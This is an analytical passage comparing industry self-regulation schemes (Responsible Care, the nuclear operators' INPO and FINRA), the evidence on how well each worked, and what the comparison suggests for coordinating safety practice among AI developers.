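King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law required plants to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, so that a pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

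Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew public attention to them.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, though that estimate depended only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier.

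Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. By comparing members' plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. A second method put the reduction at 2.99, or 69 percent. It assumes that pressure from pollution regulators gave companies a reason to join but did not itself affect accidents. If that pressure also made managers more careful about explosions, the larger estimate is too high.

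An explosion may destroy a company's own plant, so the company has reason to prevent one, but its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. AI developers may likewise find it easier to cooperate on keeping models inside their test environments than on preventing harm that customers do to other people.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant effect on accidents, and Li and colleagues found the same in a later, peer-reviewed version. They suggest that members had already made the safety improvements that served their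 own interest. The certifiers also examined management practices, and a company with an excellent procedure for setting targets can still set easy ones.

### What membership revealed about a company

Common codes can make companies harder to tell apart, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without Responsible Care, each company's own response to public pressure would have been a clue to how seriously it took pollution. Under the program, a company that phased out a solvent and one that saved paper could both truthfully report progress. Membership was also a misleading sign of a clean company, because members were dirtier on average.

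Members had also promised to make their safety policies public. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 of their plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report results that imply only about one plant in ten answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information, even though the association had by then introduced visits by industry peers.

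Investors, however, began to react differently to accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others with plants in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost these other companies about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and afterwards almost nothing. The losses shrank mainly for accidents at plants owned by Responsible Care members.

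Barnett and King think members disclosed more, so investors no longer assumed that one company's accident revealed a problem at the others. That would make companies more predictable to investors, though not necessarily to competitors. But membership may simply have reassured investors when emissions gave them little reason to be reassured. Either way, the change removed part of the original motive for the programme, because a company that loses nothing when its competitor's plant explodes has less reason to press that competitor to be careful.

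### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators bound themselves to one another much more tightly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that an accident at any plant could affect them all, so each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea.

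INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators, including some on loan from other utilities, to look for problems that an outsider might miss. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO told the Senate that it rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 after an inspection and recognises the best ones at a yearly conference of chief executives. Executives whose plants got worse ratings attend the same conference, which puts peer pressure on them to improve.

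Two further pressures make embarrassment harder to ignore. First, INPO can pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. By 2000 it had done so twice, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Second, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. With 100 reactors, $5 billion of extra damage would cost $50 million per reactor, however well its owner had run it. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, calls this a "suicide pact" and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant pays more even without an accident.

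Rees judged the arrangement a surprising success, and the industry's performance did improve. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average without improving any plant. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they could in the chemical industry. The usual accounts are also not fully independent. INPO awards the ratings that show the improvement, and it helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

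No American reactor has melted down since 1979, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of having none would be about 1 percent, so the true risk was probably lower. At 1 in 5,000, the chance of having none would be about 41 percent. The record can't show whether INPO brought the risk down to that level or whether it was already that low.

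Of the schemes considered here, INPO probably did the most to help companies predict each other's behavior. An operator who has spent two weeks inspecting another company's control room knows how its crews handle an alarm. Companies gained this knowledge through inspections and ratings, and would have learned much less from a shared rulebook alone. INPO also keeps its ratings from the public, so people living near a plant learned little about how it was run.

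### Stockbrokers and FINRA

AI developers have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. It is a private body that regulates more than 3,300 securities firms, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. Membership is compulsory, and the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*, a critical analysis, explains that a broker may not do business if FINRA revokes its membership. FINRA can also impose fines. These totalled $94 million in 2015, an average of about $24,000 for each firm it then regulated. For most firms, expulsion is a much more serious threat than a fine of that size.

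The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, in turn supervises FINRA. GAO counted 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Nine covered the transparency of its governance and activities, seven covered governance and conflicts of interest, and only two covered whether its rules worked.

These powers have not always led to strict discipline. In the early 1990s, share prices on the Nasdaq market moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which investors pay, at 25 cents or more per share, when it could have been 12.5. According to the *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, FINRA's predecessor had done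 nothing to protect the public. The predecessor later agreed to appoint a majority of representatives from outside the industry.

The Nasdaq dealers could predict each other's conduct very well, and their customers faced higher trading costs as a result. AI developers that can predict each other perfectly might also settle on a convention that suits them all, such as testing for two weeks before a release when the risk warrants ten.

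FINRA failed in a different way with Bernard Madoff, whose firm was a member. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) recounts that neither the SEC nor FINRA uncovered his fraud, which newspapers put at $50 billion. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

FINRA's free public database, BrokerCheck, shows brokers' disciplinary records, which help people predict who will break the rules. In 2019 Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct later. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found work elsewhere in the industry within a year.

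The records are also incomplete, because brokers can ask arbitrators to delete a complaint. InvestmentNews' *Finra efforts fail to reduce brokers' record-cleansing* (2015) reports a count by the same lawyers' association, in which arbitrators agreed in 87.8 percent of the settled cases where a broker asked for a deletion. Some of those complaints were probably unfounded, but a customer who has settled has little reason to object to a deletion, and later customers never learn of the complaint.

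### Inspection, sanctions and a shared bill

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Members of the trade association | Nobody by law, but insurance is hard to get outside it | Every broker that deals with the public |
| Who checks | The company itself, and later industry peers | Experienced plant operators | FINRA's staff, under SEC supervision |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | A report to the NRC, which can shut a plant | Loss of the right to do business |
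| How one member's failure costs the rest | Damage to reputation | Compulsory payments after a large accident | Levies to compensate a failed broker's customers |
| Measured result | No faster fall in emissions, but probably fewer accidents | Much better performance, with several possible causes | No comparison group |

The most successful scheme combined expert inspection, a regulator with real power and shared financial liability for accidents. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which describes King's research, also stresses outside pressure, impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules. King and Lenox think sanctions have to come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association has legal and practical reasons to be lenient with its members.

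Inspection alone seems to achieve little, given what happened when Responsible Care added certification. It is hard to say which condition matters most. INPO had all of them at once, so its record can't show whether it would have worked without shared liability, for example.

Whether shared liability leads firms to monitor each other also depends on how many firms share it. The 26 utilities that ran America's reactors in 2011 were few enough to watch each other. Brokers were not. After the Madoff fraud, the fund that compensates customers of failed brokers replaced a flat levy of $150 a year with 0.25 percent of each firm's net operating revenue. A firm with $10 million in revenue then owed $25,000, but it could hardly monitor thousands of other brokers to avoid the next increase.

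### How far AI differs

In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power than like finance, since only a handful of American companies train the most advanced models. These companies could share the cost of accidents in a similar way. If a careless developer caused $10 billion of damage and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 billion. That would give the careful ones a strong reason to inspect the careless one, but it would also let the careless one pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion. To keep it from relying on the others, the pool would have to charge risky members more, as the nuclear insurer does, and that would require trustworthy risk ratings. No such pool could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

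Competition is a bigger obstacle. In the 1980s most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could help a plant in Georgia without his employer losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see training methods that are very valuable to OpenAI. Inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the industry, where fewer people have the necessary expertise. A developer that expects enormous rewards for reaching AGI first may also ignore penalties that would deter a utility.

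The oil industry faced some of these difficulties after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A presidential commission considered a body modelled on INPO, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body to work alongside strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The commission saw that oil companies, too, depended on the reputation of their worst performer, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that it also saw differences that would make INPO hard to copy. Although the commission thought the industry's main lobby group unsuitable for the job, the industry set up its new safety centre inside that group in 2011.

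AI also changes much faster than a reactor. INPO could inspect plants every two years because their basic design stayed the same between visits. OpenAI changed its safety practices several times between July and November 2026. Responsible Care took about 16 years to make outside certification compulsory, and an AI standards body that moved at that pace would mostly certify models that were no longer in use.

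Foreign rivals also weaken the sanctions in AI. An American household can't buy power from a Chinese reactor, and a broker expelled by FINRA can't legally keep serving American customers from abroad. But an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Expelling a developer from an American standards body would not affect such a model, and strict rules for members might lead some customers to switch to it.

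Outsiders would also need data to judge whether an AI standards body worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government had required both members and non-members to report their emissions since before the programme began. The AI equivalent would be a count of serious incidents at every developer, with a record of how hard each had searched for them. Predictability would need a separate measure. Before a rival's release, each developer could write down what tests and safeguards it expected, and an independent body could later compare those forecasts with what the rival did.
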